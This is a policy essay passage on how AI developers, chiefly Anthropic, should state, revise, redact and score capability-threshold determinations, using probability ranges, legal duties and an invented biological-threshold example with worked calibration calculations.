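METR's review doesn't strictly contradict the August report either, since a "plausible" claim can still be false. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards the view that the July models had not crossed the threshold. Somebody who read only METR's headline finding would probably guess the opposite. METR could have prevented this by adding a number such as "about 35 per cent" (an invented figure), or at least the words "but less likely than not".

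The two prospectus amendments are the hardest to interpret. Suppose Anthropic "expects" a doubling once it thinks the probability is at least some level e. It then meets the threshold when

P(doubling) ≥ e.

On this reading, "may imminently meet" meant that the probability was below e but might soon reach it. If e was 50 per cent, Anthropic's estimate could have moved in those eight days from 45 to 55 per cent, which would be a small revision, or from 20 to 90 per cent, which would be alarming. Anthropic has not published a value for e, and the amendment doesn't specify which future models the company had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

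Removing the sentence adds to the confusion. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, so the sentence still seemed to be true of that model. An investor comparing the two versions could reasonably wonder whether an unreleased model had crossed it.

Readers also saw "twice" used in several senses. Anthropic's threshold compares the pace with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. METR's estimate uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. The news agency AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. These could be three different ratios. If AI was already helping significantly in 2025, METR's baseline is too fast for Anthropic's purpose, and a factor of two on METR's measure would be more than two on Anthropic's. Anthropic wrote in August that it was fairly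 confident the 2025 speedup came from causes other than AI.

Whether a determination concerns a model or the company also affects what the company must do next. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one over the research threshold. The 10 November determination doesn't name a model, so on a literal reading, Anthropic could meet the threshold without triggering the review. METR's work suggests that Anthropic would probably seek a review anyway.

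Another clause applies if Anthropic has developed, or will "imminently" develop, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. The company must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. An investor who read "may imminently meet" would want to know whether that clause applied. Anthropic wrote only that it was evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold and would publish further reports.

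### One core statement

A core statement for 10 November could have looked like this, with Anthropic's real figures in place of these invented ones:

"Anthropic has met the AI research threshold in version 3.4 of its policy, because we expect AI to double our pace of progress. We put the chance of that doubling by June 2027 at 75 per cent (range 60 to 90), and the chance that it has already happened at 40 per cent (range 20 to 60). We do not think any released model, including Claude Mythos 5.2, has met the threshold by itself. We cannot publish the forecasts behind these figures, but an outside evaluator will review them. We will update this statement by 1 February."

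The first sentence makes clear that the statement is about the company, and the third covers the model. Two probabilities are necessary because "observe or expect" joins two questions that can have different answers. The same four sentences would go into the prospectus, the system card, the board papers and any notice on the website. The card and the amendment came out a day apart, so Anthropic could have delayed one by a day so that they matched.

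Each audience then gets its own additions.

| Audience | What to add to the core statement |
|---|---|
| Board | The full evidence, any dissent among the assessors, the cost of each kind of mistake, and the last useful date for a decision |
| Regulator | The threshold's exact text, the legal duty the report fulfils, the unredacted evidence, and earlier determinations on the same threshold |
| Investors | The commitments that the determination triggers, their likely cost, and how long they could delay a release |
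| Public | A plain description of the threshold, the products affected, who has checked the determination, and what kind of evidence the company is withholding |

Without shared wording, small differences build up. A drafter adapting the core statement for customers will tend to make it milder, and one adapting it for a risk disclosure will tend to make it graver. The two versions can end up far apart even if both drafters are honest, and journalists, regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers will compare them. Outdated statements also stay in use longer. Dating the core statement and requiring the company to replace it everywhere on the same day would help.

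Lawyers may object to the shared sentences because a prospectus has its own conventions and companies must be careful about publicity during a share sale. When Anthropic (2026) filed its prospectus, it announced that it would make the offering only by means of a prospectus, and US rules restrict other communications that could stir up demand for the shares. These limits may be why the determination first appeared in the prospectus. But Anthropic published a system card and a product launch announcement in the same two weeks, so it could evidently still tell the public about its models. Its lawyers would need to approve the shared sentences once, before any of the documents went out.

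If the core statement is wrong, every document that repeats it will also be wrong. But it is easier to correct the same sentence in four documents than to find four differently worded versions of the error.

### What the law requires

The main legal texts require a developer to explain its assessment or forbid it to mislead, and their requirements about uncertainty follow from these duties. None of them requires the developer to give a probability or use a likelihood scale.

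The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most detailed. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Before putting one of the most capable models on the market, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The explanation must include safety margins that allow for uncertainties, such as tests that failed to draw out a model's full ability. Risk estimates can be in numbers or words. Signatories must also estimate when they will first have a model beyond the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, either of which would have told readers much more than "may imminently meet".

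California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they assess capability thresholds. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest range with a record of its basis should fit that exception well. A flat "not met" would be harder to defend if the company had written in private documents that a crossing was plausible.

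Research acceleration does not fit neatly into SB 53. The law defines catastrophic risk by specific kinds of incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage, and faster research is at most a step towards one of these. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and leaves statutory definitions to separate compliance documents. The phrase could therefore have different meanings in a risk report and a filing with the state, so the core statement should avoid it or define it.

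New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law but requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. A threshold determination isn't an incident, so that deadline won't normally apply. New York changed its law substantially after passing it, so it's worth checking the current text of each law before every publication.

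US securities law is less specific about AI and probably the most expensive to get wrong. When a registration statement takes effect, it must not contain an untrue statement of a material fact or omit a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude, so a 10 per cent chance of something that would transform the company can be material. In *Omnicare* (2015), the court held that a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company omits facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. A company that says "We do not believe we have met the threshold" could mislead investors in this way if it omits that its own central estimate was just below the line.

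The federal appeals court that covers California has also let investors sue Alphabet and Facebook for describing risks as merely possible when they had already happened. Those rulings encourage corrections like the one Anthropic made between October and November, when it went from warning that it might miss an acceleration to admitting that it had missed one before. The statutory protection for forward-looking statements does not cover initial public offerings, so a company going public has less legal protection than usual for its forecasts.

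Consumer-protection law applies to launch pages and advertisements, and can also apply to a system card that customers rely on. The Federal Trade Commission can act against claims or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Because it considers the overall impression, a caveat deep inside a long system card may not correct a misleading headline. Putting the likelihood in the core statement reduces this risk because readers see the caveat with the claim.

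Anthropic (2026) asked governments for stricter rules in its June proposals. It recommended banning intentionally false or materially misleading statements about required evaluations and disclosures. It also proposed that companies certify every year that they have followed their safety frameworks, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation.

### Reasons to understate and reasons to overstate

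A developer that reports a threshold as "not met" avoids the cost of safeguards and awkward questions from regulators, and it reassures business customers. The people who make the determination usually also want the release to go ahead. Developers may be further tempted to report "not met" for the research threshold, because a company that admits it may soon lose track of its own acceleration invites calls to stop.

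But a developer can also gain from exaggerating a model's danger, because a dangerous model is also an impressive one. On 9 November, Anthropic had good reason to impress. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) told customers that the new model had solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A company selling shares may be happy for investors to believe that its research is about to accelerate sharply. The law also encourages companies to emphasise risks in their prospectuses, since shareholders can sue over an omitted risk but rarely over a disclosed one that never materialised.

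Critics have accused Anthropic of both overstating and understating the dangers of AI. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, the company suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown in AI development. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that the company's warning was right but understated the risks and the difficulty of controlling the technology. Criticism from both sides is no evidence that a company has struck the right balance, because it could easily be overstating what its models can do and understating how badly things could go.

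Using the same wording for every audience reduces the temptation to exaggerate to investors or offer customers too much reassurance, because an exaggeration that excites investors would also alarm regulators, and shareholders could sue over a reassurance meant for customers. The risk is that the company settles on wording too vague for anyone to object to, such as "may imminently meet." Requiring a probability in the core statement makes this much harder.

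Outside evaluators have incentives too. METR ran its September tests under an unpaid agreement, which removes one obvious conflict of interest, but it still needs the company's cooperation to see confidential data. For the November documents, METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on what was removed. Every reviewer should insist on this right, because readers can allow for missing evidence only if they know it is missing.

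### What a developer can reasonably redact

The case for secrecy is unusually strong with this threshold. A detailed account of how one company doubled its pace of research could help others do the same, and bring forward the danger the threshold is meant to warn about. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions to METR's broader assessment, saying they were aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The explanation is plausible, but the redactions also protect the company's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which motive was behind any particular redaction.

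METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Zinner, the withheld material included forecasts of how future models would perform. Five days later, Anthropic based its determination on expectations of future models, so the public knew the determination but couldn't examine the most relevant evidence for it. METR's documents can't replace that evidence because they predate the determination.

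Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone leave room to argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not accelerated, but that the unreleased models make the acceleration clear. Including the newest of them raised one estimate of the speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. He also writes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. If specialists misjudged the trend from public evidence, ordinary readers were unlikely to judge it correctly.

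Anthropic proposed in June that readers should be able to follow most of the reasoning in a risk report from public information, and reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone who had seen everything. This is a good test of public reporting. The August report arguably passed it on the level of risk, since METR read the private version and agreed that the risk was low. It did worse on the acceleration, which METR thought the public version understated.

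A developer can usually protect its methods without hiding how strongly the evidence points one way. Suppose public evidence alone suggests a 30 per cent chance of a crossing, and the withheld evidence is three times as likely to appear if the company has crossed as if it hasn't. In odds, the calculation is

(30 / 70) × 3 = 9 / 7,

which is a probability of about 56 per cent. The company could publish "the withheld evidence favours a crossing by about three to one" without giving away anything about its training methods. An outside reviewer who has seen the evidence should check that figure, because a company could easily shade it. The calculation also assumes that the withheld evidence doesn't just repeat what is already public.

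A developer should never redact the determination, its likelihood or which way the withheld evidence points. It should list the kinds of evidence it has withheld, as METR did in a table in its assessment, and set a date for reconsidering each redaction, since a research secret may be worth little after a year. It should also give regulators the full version in confidence. California's law already requires developers to describe and justify redactions in the documents it makes them publish, and to keep the unredacted information for five years.

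If officials can't get the evidence this way, they will look for other ways. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for giving METR so much access and accepted that there would be no report without the redactions, but he also urged Congress to subpoena the full version. A company that wants to choose how it shares its evidence has good reason to show it to a regulator before announcing the determination.

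## A worked report, with its revision and its score

The developer, the model (Tern 3) and the threshold (B1) in this example are invented. A model crosses B1 if it can significantly help somebody with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon. Tern 3 scored close to the maximum on both of the developer's main tests. Five assessors then separately estimated the probability that it crosses B1 as 15, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent. The median is 30 per cent.

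### The March determination

The developer's first draft is poor:

> We cannot rule out that Tern 3 meets our biological threshold. Out of an abundance of caution, we are launching it with enhanced protections. We have moderate confidence that it is unlikely to pose a significant risk, and we will continue to monitor the situation closely.

The draft repeats faults described earlier. The phrase "cannot rule out" fits almost any probability, and the last sentence mixes confidence with likelihood and capability with risk. "Monitor the situation" does not commit the company to any test or date. Readers could not tell from the draft that one assessor in five thought a crossing was as likely as not. ODNI's Directive 203 warns against this kind of writing, telling analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

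The finished page reads:

> **Tern 3 and threshold B1: determination of 3 March 2027 (invented example)**
>
> We put the chance that Tern 3 crosses B1 at 30 per cent (range 15 to 50 per cent), which is "unlikely" on the scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203. This is the median of five assessors' separate estimates, and the range runs from the lowest to the highest. Our confidence in this estimate is low. Tern 3 scored near the maximum on our two main tests, so they no longer show whether a model is just below B1 or well above it, and nobody has yet tested whether it helps novices in a laboratory. As a precaution, we are applying all the B1 safeguards, which are filters on dangerous requests, identity checks for biology customers and tighter security for the model's weights. We will keep them on unless the whole range falls below 5 per cent. The assessors disagree about practical skill.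 The one who gave 50 per cent thinks Tern 3's advice on failed experiments would help many novices succeed. The one who gave 15 per cent thinks novices fail mainly through clumsy technique, which written advice can't fix. We will have results in June from a trial with 60 novices, half of whom will attempt a harmless substitute task with Tern 3 and half with only a search engine. If the Tern 3 group succeeds at least twice as often as the other, our estimate will rise to about 63 per cent. Otherwise it will fall to about 10 per cent. We put the chance of the higher result at 38 per cent. This determination covers the release version of Tern 3, with web search and without safeguards, under the text of B1 in version 2.1 of our policy. In March 2028 an outside panel will decide whether the model crossed B1 under that text, or record that it cannot tell. We will then publish our score.

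"Unlikely" describes only the median. The range runs from "very unlikely" to "roughly even chance", so a journalist who quoted the word alone would mislead people. The report includes a paragraph on dissent because five answers of 30 per cent would have produced the same median, and a board should treat that agreement differently from a split. Developers rarely volunteer that their assessors disagreed. According to The Next Web, senior people at Anthropic argued for and against raising the misalignment rating in August 2026, and readers learned of it from a review of the report that the company had one of its own models write.

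### The July revision

In the trial, 17 of the 30 novices with Tern 3 complete the task, compared with 7 of the 30 with a search engine. The assessors had agreed beforehand that a gap this large had an 80 per cent chance of appearing if the model crosses B1 and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. The result is therefore four times as probable if the model crosses. A 30 per cent chance is the same as odds of 3 to 7, and the new evidence multiplies those odds by four:

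(3 / 7) × 4 = 12 / 7.

Odds of 12 to 7 correspond to a probability of 12/19, or about 63 per cent. The opposite result would have divided the odds by four, giving 3 to 28, or about 10 per cent. The 38 per cent forecast comes from the same figures, since 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. If a real trial could have more than two results, the assessors would need a factor for each.

If each assessor multiplies their own odds by four, all five estimates rise.

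| | Lowest | Second | Median | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 15% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| July | 41% | 50% | 63% | 73% | 80% |

The range is slightly wider than before, at 39 points instead of 35. The assessors agree about what the trial showed, but they started from different estimates, and the trial didn't narrow the gap. The factor of four is also the least certain number here. A factor of two would have given an estimate of 46 per cent, and a factor of ten would have given 81. Fixing the factor before the trial keeps the developer from picking a convenient one afterwards, but it doesn't make the factor correct. If the substitute task is much easier than making a weapon, a model well short of B1 could also have produced this result, and the factor should be close to one.

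The revised page reads:

> **Tern 3 and threshold B1, determination of 12 July 2027, updating that of 3 March (invented example).** We now put the chance that Tern 3 crosses B1 at 63 per cent (range 41 to 80 per cent), which is "likely" on the Directive 203 scale. In March we put it at 30 per cent (range 15 to 50 per cent), which is "unlikely". The estimate rose because 17 of 30 novices in our trial completed the substitute task with Tern 3, compared with 7 of 30 who had only a search engine. Before the trial, we judged that a gap this large would be four times as probable if the model crosses B1 as if it does not. The model, the threshold and the assessors are the same as in March. Our confidence is now moderate, which by our published definition requires at least one direct test with novices. The trial was small, and the substitute task may be easier than making a weapon. We are keeping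 the B1 safeguards on and have cancelled the version with weaker filters that we had planned to offer universities in August. The most sceptical assessor now gives 41 per cent, and thinks the task rewarded planning more than laboratory technique. We will have results from a second trial, with a harder task, in November, and will publish a new estimate by 1 December.

Without the sentence about what has stayed the same, readers might think the developer had retrained the model or rewritten the threshold. The page gives 63 per cent rather than rounding to 65 so that anyone can redo the calculation.

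ODNI wants explanations of a changed judgement to be short and free of boilerplate, which would rule out phrases like "following further analysis". It also lets recurring reports omit the fact that a judgement hasn't changed. Omitting it is poor practice for thresholds, because readers can't tell whether the assessors found nothing new or didn't look again. A dated line with the words "reviewed, no change" is enough.

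The Mythos 5.1 system card has one revision in roughly the right form. Anthropic gave the new misalignment rating, "low rather than very low", and explained the reason in the next sentence. Earlier, on 25 June 2026, Anthropic had replaced "low" with "very low" in the executive summary of the Mythos 5 card to match the body. This corrected a mistake, but anyone comparing two saved copies could easily have thought the risk had fallen. Anthropic's dated list of changes explained the correction. Every developer should keep such a list and mark each entry as either a correction or a change of judgement.

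The old page should also stay online, since a score applies to what the developer said at the time. METR did this with its review of Anthropic's February report, publishing the original and updated versions together with an appendix on the differences. It also promised another version if Anthropic's edits affected METR's opinions.

### Scoring one determination

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a crossing, 0 for none), so lower is better. Somebody who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

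| Determination | Score if Tern 3 crosses B1 | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| March, 30% | (0.30 − 1)² = 0.490 | (0.30 − 0)² = 0.090 |
| July, 63% | (0.63 − 1)² = 0.137 | (0.63 − 0)² = 0.397 |

If Tern 3 turns out not to cross B1, the revision will have made the developer's score much worse, even though the assessors were right to revise. They could only go by the evidence they had. On their July view, the expected score for saying 63 per cent is

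0.63 × 0.137 + 0.37 × 0.397 = 0.233.

Keeping the March figure would have given an expected score of 0.342, and softening the new one to 50 per cent would have given 0.250. The assessors get the best expected score by reporting the figure they believe, so they have no reason under the Brier score to report a different one.

A single score is almost no evidence of skill. If Tern 3 does cross B1, the March estimate scores 0.49, which is worse than the score from always saying 50 per cent. But the estimate may still have been exactly right, because events with a 30 per cent chance happen three times in ten.

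### Calibration over many determinations

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the statements turn out true, so measuring it takes many determinations. If a developer gives 40 models a 30 per cent chance each of crossing a threshold, about 12 should cross it. If 20 do, the estimates were almost certainly too low, because accurate estimates would lead to 20 or more crossings less than 1 per cent of the time. Ten determinations are far too few, because even with accurate estimates, five or more of the ten models would cross about 15 per cent of the time. A developer that makes four such determinations a year would need a decade to reach 40, and successive versions of a model are so alike that those 40 would provide less evidence than 40 independent cases.

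As well as being well calibrated, estimates have to be higher for models that cross the threshold than for those that don't, which is called discrimination. If three models in ten cross, a developer could give every model 30 per cent and be perfectly calibrated, but its board couldn't tell from the estimates which models need safeguards.

The best evidence on whether professionals can manage both comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had put a number out of ten beside each forecast in internal drafts, though not in the finished reports. Experts from outside the unit judged what had happened. The average Brier score was 0.074, and 94 per cent of the forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent. The score breaks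 down as

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074.

Someone who always forecast the overall frequency of the events would have scored 0.240. The analysts' discrimination lowered this by 0.182, and their imperfect calibration raised it by 0.016.

Their main fault was underconfidence, with probabilities too close to 50 per cent. Moving each one away from 50 per cent by a fixed rule, such as changing 75 per cent to 90, cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations to study their own forecasts before copying the rule. An AI developer's assessors might be overconfident, and the rule would then worsen their calibration.

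Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, doubted that the Canadian results showed unusual skill. Over half the forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many questions were easy. Also, 96 per cent of the forecasts concerned the next year. Experts had rated the questions' difficulty only after the outcomes were known, when events tend to look more predictable than they were. The best teams in the US forecasting tournament achieved similar scores over similar periods.

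*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), a later study, answered part of this. It translated the likelihood words in 2,013 forecasts into numbers and again found very good calibration, with some underconfidence. The near-certain forecasts discriminated worse than the others, but they should have discriminated best if easy questions explained the results. This is decent evidence that the skill was real, although it doesn't show that the analysts would do as well on harder questions.

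The forecasts that Mandel and Barnes could not score may matter more to developers. In the 2017 study, 1,609 of the 3,622 forecasts (44 per cent) were unusable, which they attribute to imprecise language. In the first study, about 16 per cent had no number because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might". About a fifth of the forecasts with numbers had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the analyst had not clearly defined the event. A forecast that a model "may cross the threshold" would have been unusable because it had no number, and one with a vaguely worded threshold because its outcome was ambiguous.

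*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy and so don't know how good their forecasts are. It also reports that the Canadian forecasts became substantially less accurate if readers supplied their own meanings for the likelihood words. A developer that publishes only words could therefore have an excellent internal score while its readers get much worse estimates.

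### Why threshold determinations are harder to score

Mandel and Barnes scored only predictions and set aside the quarter of judgements that explained something, such as the cause of an event. A threshold determination isn't a prediction either, and we may never learn whether it was correct, so the outside panel in the Tern 3 example may well have to record that it cannot tell.

The evidence that does arrive is also lopsided. A successful demonstration can show that a model has an ability, but a failed test may only mean that the test was poor. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this, in which tests can reveal only a lower limit on how dangerous a system is. In its simplest form, if a system is a distance d above the threshold and the tests have a constant sensitivity r, then

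chance of detecting the crossing = 1 − e^(−r × d).

With r at 0.5, the tests would catch 78 per cent of systems three units over the threshold, but only 39 per cent of those one unit over, which are the hardest to judge. The distances and sensitivities are illustrative, since nobody can yet measure either well.

Missed crossings make a developer's estimates look more accurate than they are. If Tern 3 is over B1 but nobody detects it, a scorer who records "not crossed" will give the March estimate 0.09 instead of 0.49. An estimate of 5 per cent would look nearly perfect. Developers with weak tests and low estimates would then have the best scores. If no crossing is found, the outcome should count as "not crossed" only if the test would probably have caught one, and as "unresolved" otherwise. The developer should publish the number of unresolved cases next to its average.

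Changing a threshold causes a different problem, because no one may be responsible for applying the old text, and the cases that disappear from the record may not be a random sample. Mowshowitz expects developers to rewrite a threshold, or find another way to ignore it, when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. If he is right, rewriting will tend to remove crossings from the record and leave the other cases in. The solution is to score each determination against the text in force on its date, as promised on the Tern 3 page.

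Outside forecasters face this problem too. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025) covers Levels 4 and 5 of Anthropic's thresholds for AI research. The forecast dates are August 2027 and February 2028. Anthropic replaced its Level 4 threshold in February 2026, so someone will have to decide whether a report under different wording counts. Only two people have made forecasts. The question is also about what Anthropic will report, not what its models can do.

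Another weakness of the Brier score is that it treats both kinds of mistake alike. A forecast of 30 per cent for a model that crosses the threshold gets a penalty of 0.49, and so does a forecast of 70 per cent for one that doesn't. For a weapons threshold, the first mistake is usually far worse. Tetlock and Mellers remark that analysts who were wrong only once, but missed World War III, should not expect public acclaim. Because a good average can hide such misses, a developer should list every crossing to which it had given a low probability.

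### What a developer can score sooner

A forecast of a specified test result is the easiest thing to score. The invented developer gave a 38 per cent chance that novices with Tern 3 would succeed at least twice as often. Four months later the test showed that they did, so the forecast scores (0.38 − 1)² = 0.38. Ten or twenty such forecasts a year would give a board some idea of whether its assessors are overconfident.

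Anthropic already has a suitable test in CoBench, which measures how many of the company's past technical problems a model can correctly diagnose. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8, while Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score 85. Before testing its next model, Anthropic could publish the probabilities that it will score above, for example, 75 and above 85. This would check how well its assessors predict test results, but not whether a model that scores 85 could replace research staff.

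A later determination gives a provisional score for an earlier one. If the July estimate of 63 per cent is the best available view of Tern 3, the March estimate has an expected score of 0.342, compared with 0.233 for the July estimate. The weakness of this method is that people are scoring their own work and may be slow to admit how wrong they were.

The direction of the revisions is a better check, because it doesn't depend on knowing the truth. Assessors who expect their estimate to rise should raise it now, so over many determinations the changes should average about zero. If a developer's estimates for its models rise by 15 points on average after further testing, its first estimates are too low. The comparison should cover only estimates for the same model, since a stronger successor would get a higher figure anyway. The check should use the average change rather than the number of rises,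 because several small increases can balance one large fall.

Outside reviews can supply a second estimate. The reviewer should write down a probability before seeing the developer's, and the two should appear side by side. ODNI similarly expects analysts to tell readers about significant differences between agencies. In its review of the February report, METR could have given two probabilities, one based on Anthropic's evidence alone and one that included later evidence, to show how much the later evidence mattered. A reviewer and a developer can agree and still both be wrong, especially if they relied on the same tests.

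By December 2026, no AI developer or outside evaluator appears to have published numerical scores for its own threshold determinations. Most couldn't, because they hadn't published probabilities. The closest case is the August correction that raised Anthropic's February rating for chemical and biological risk. The company had discovered that its filters against weapons requests had been off for eleven months on its contractors' feedback platforms. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. An automated search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

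Anthropic was right to lower its own rating despite the apparent lack of harm, which was partly luck. The February rating had overlooked a real gap. But nobody can score the change, because the old and new ratings are both undefined adjectives.

Under Anthropic's policy, risk reports are supposed to review past decisions, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic gave this review only part of one page in the February report, which is understandable in the first report of a series. A table of past determinations, including unresolved ones, would fit in the same space. It would list the probability, the threshold text, the evidence since then and the score for each.
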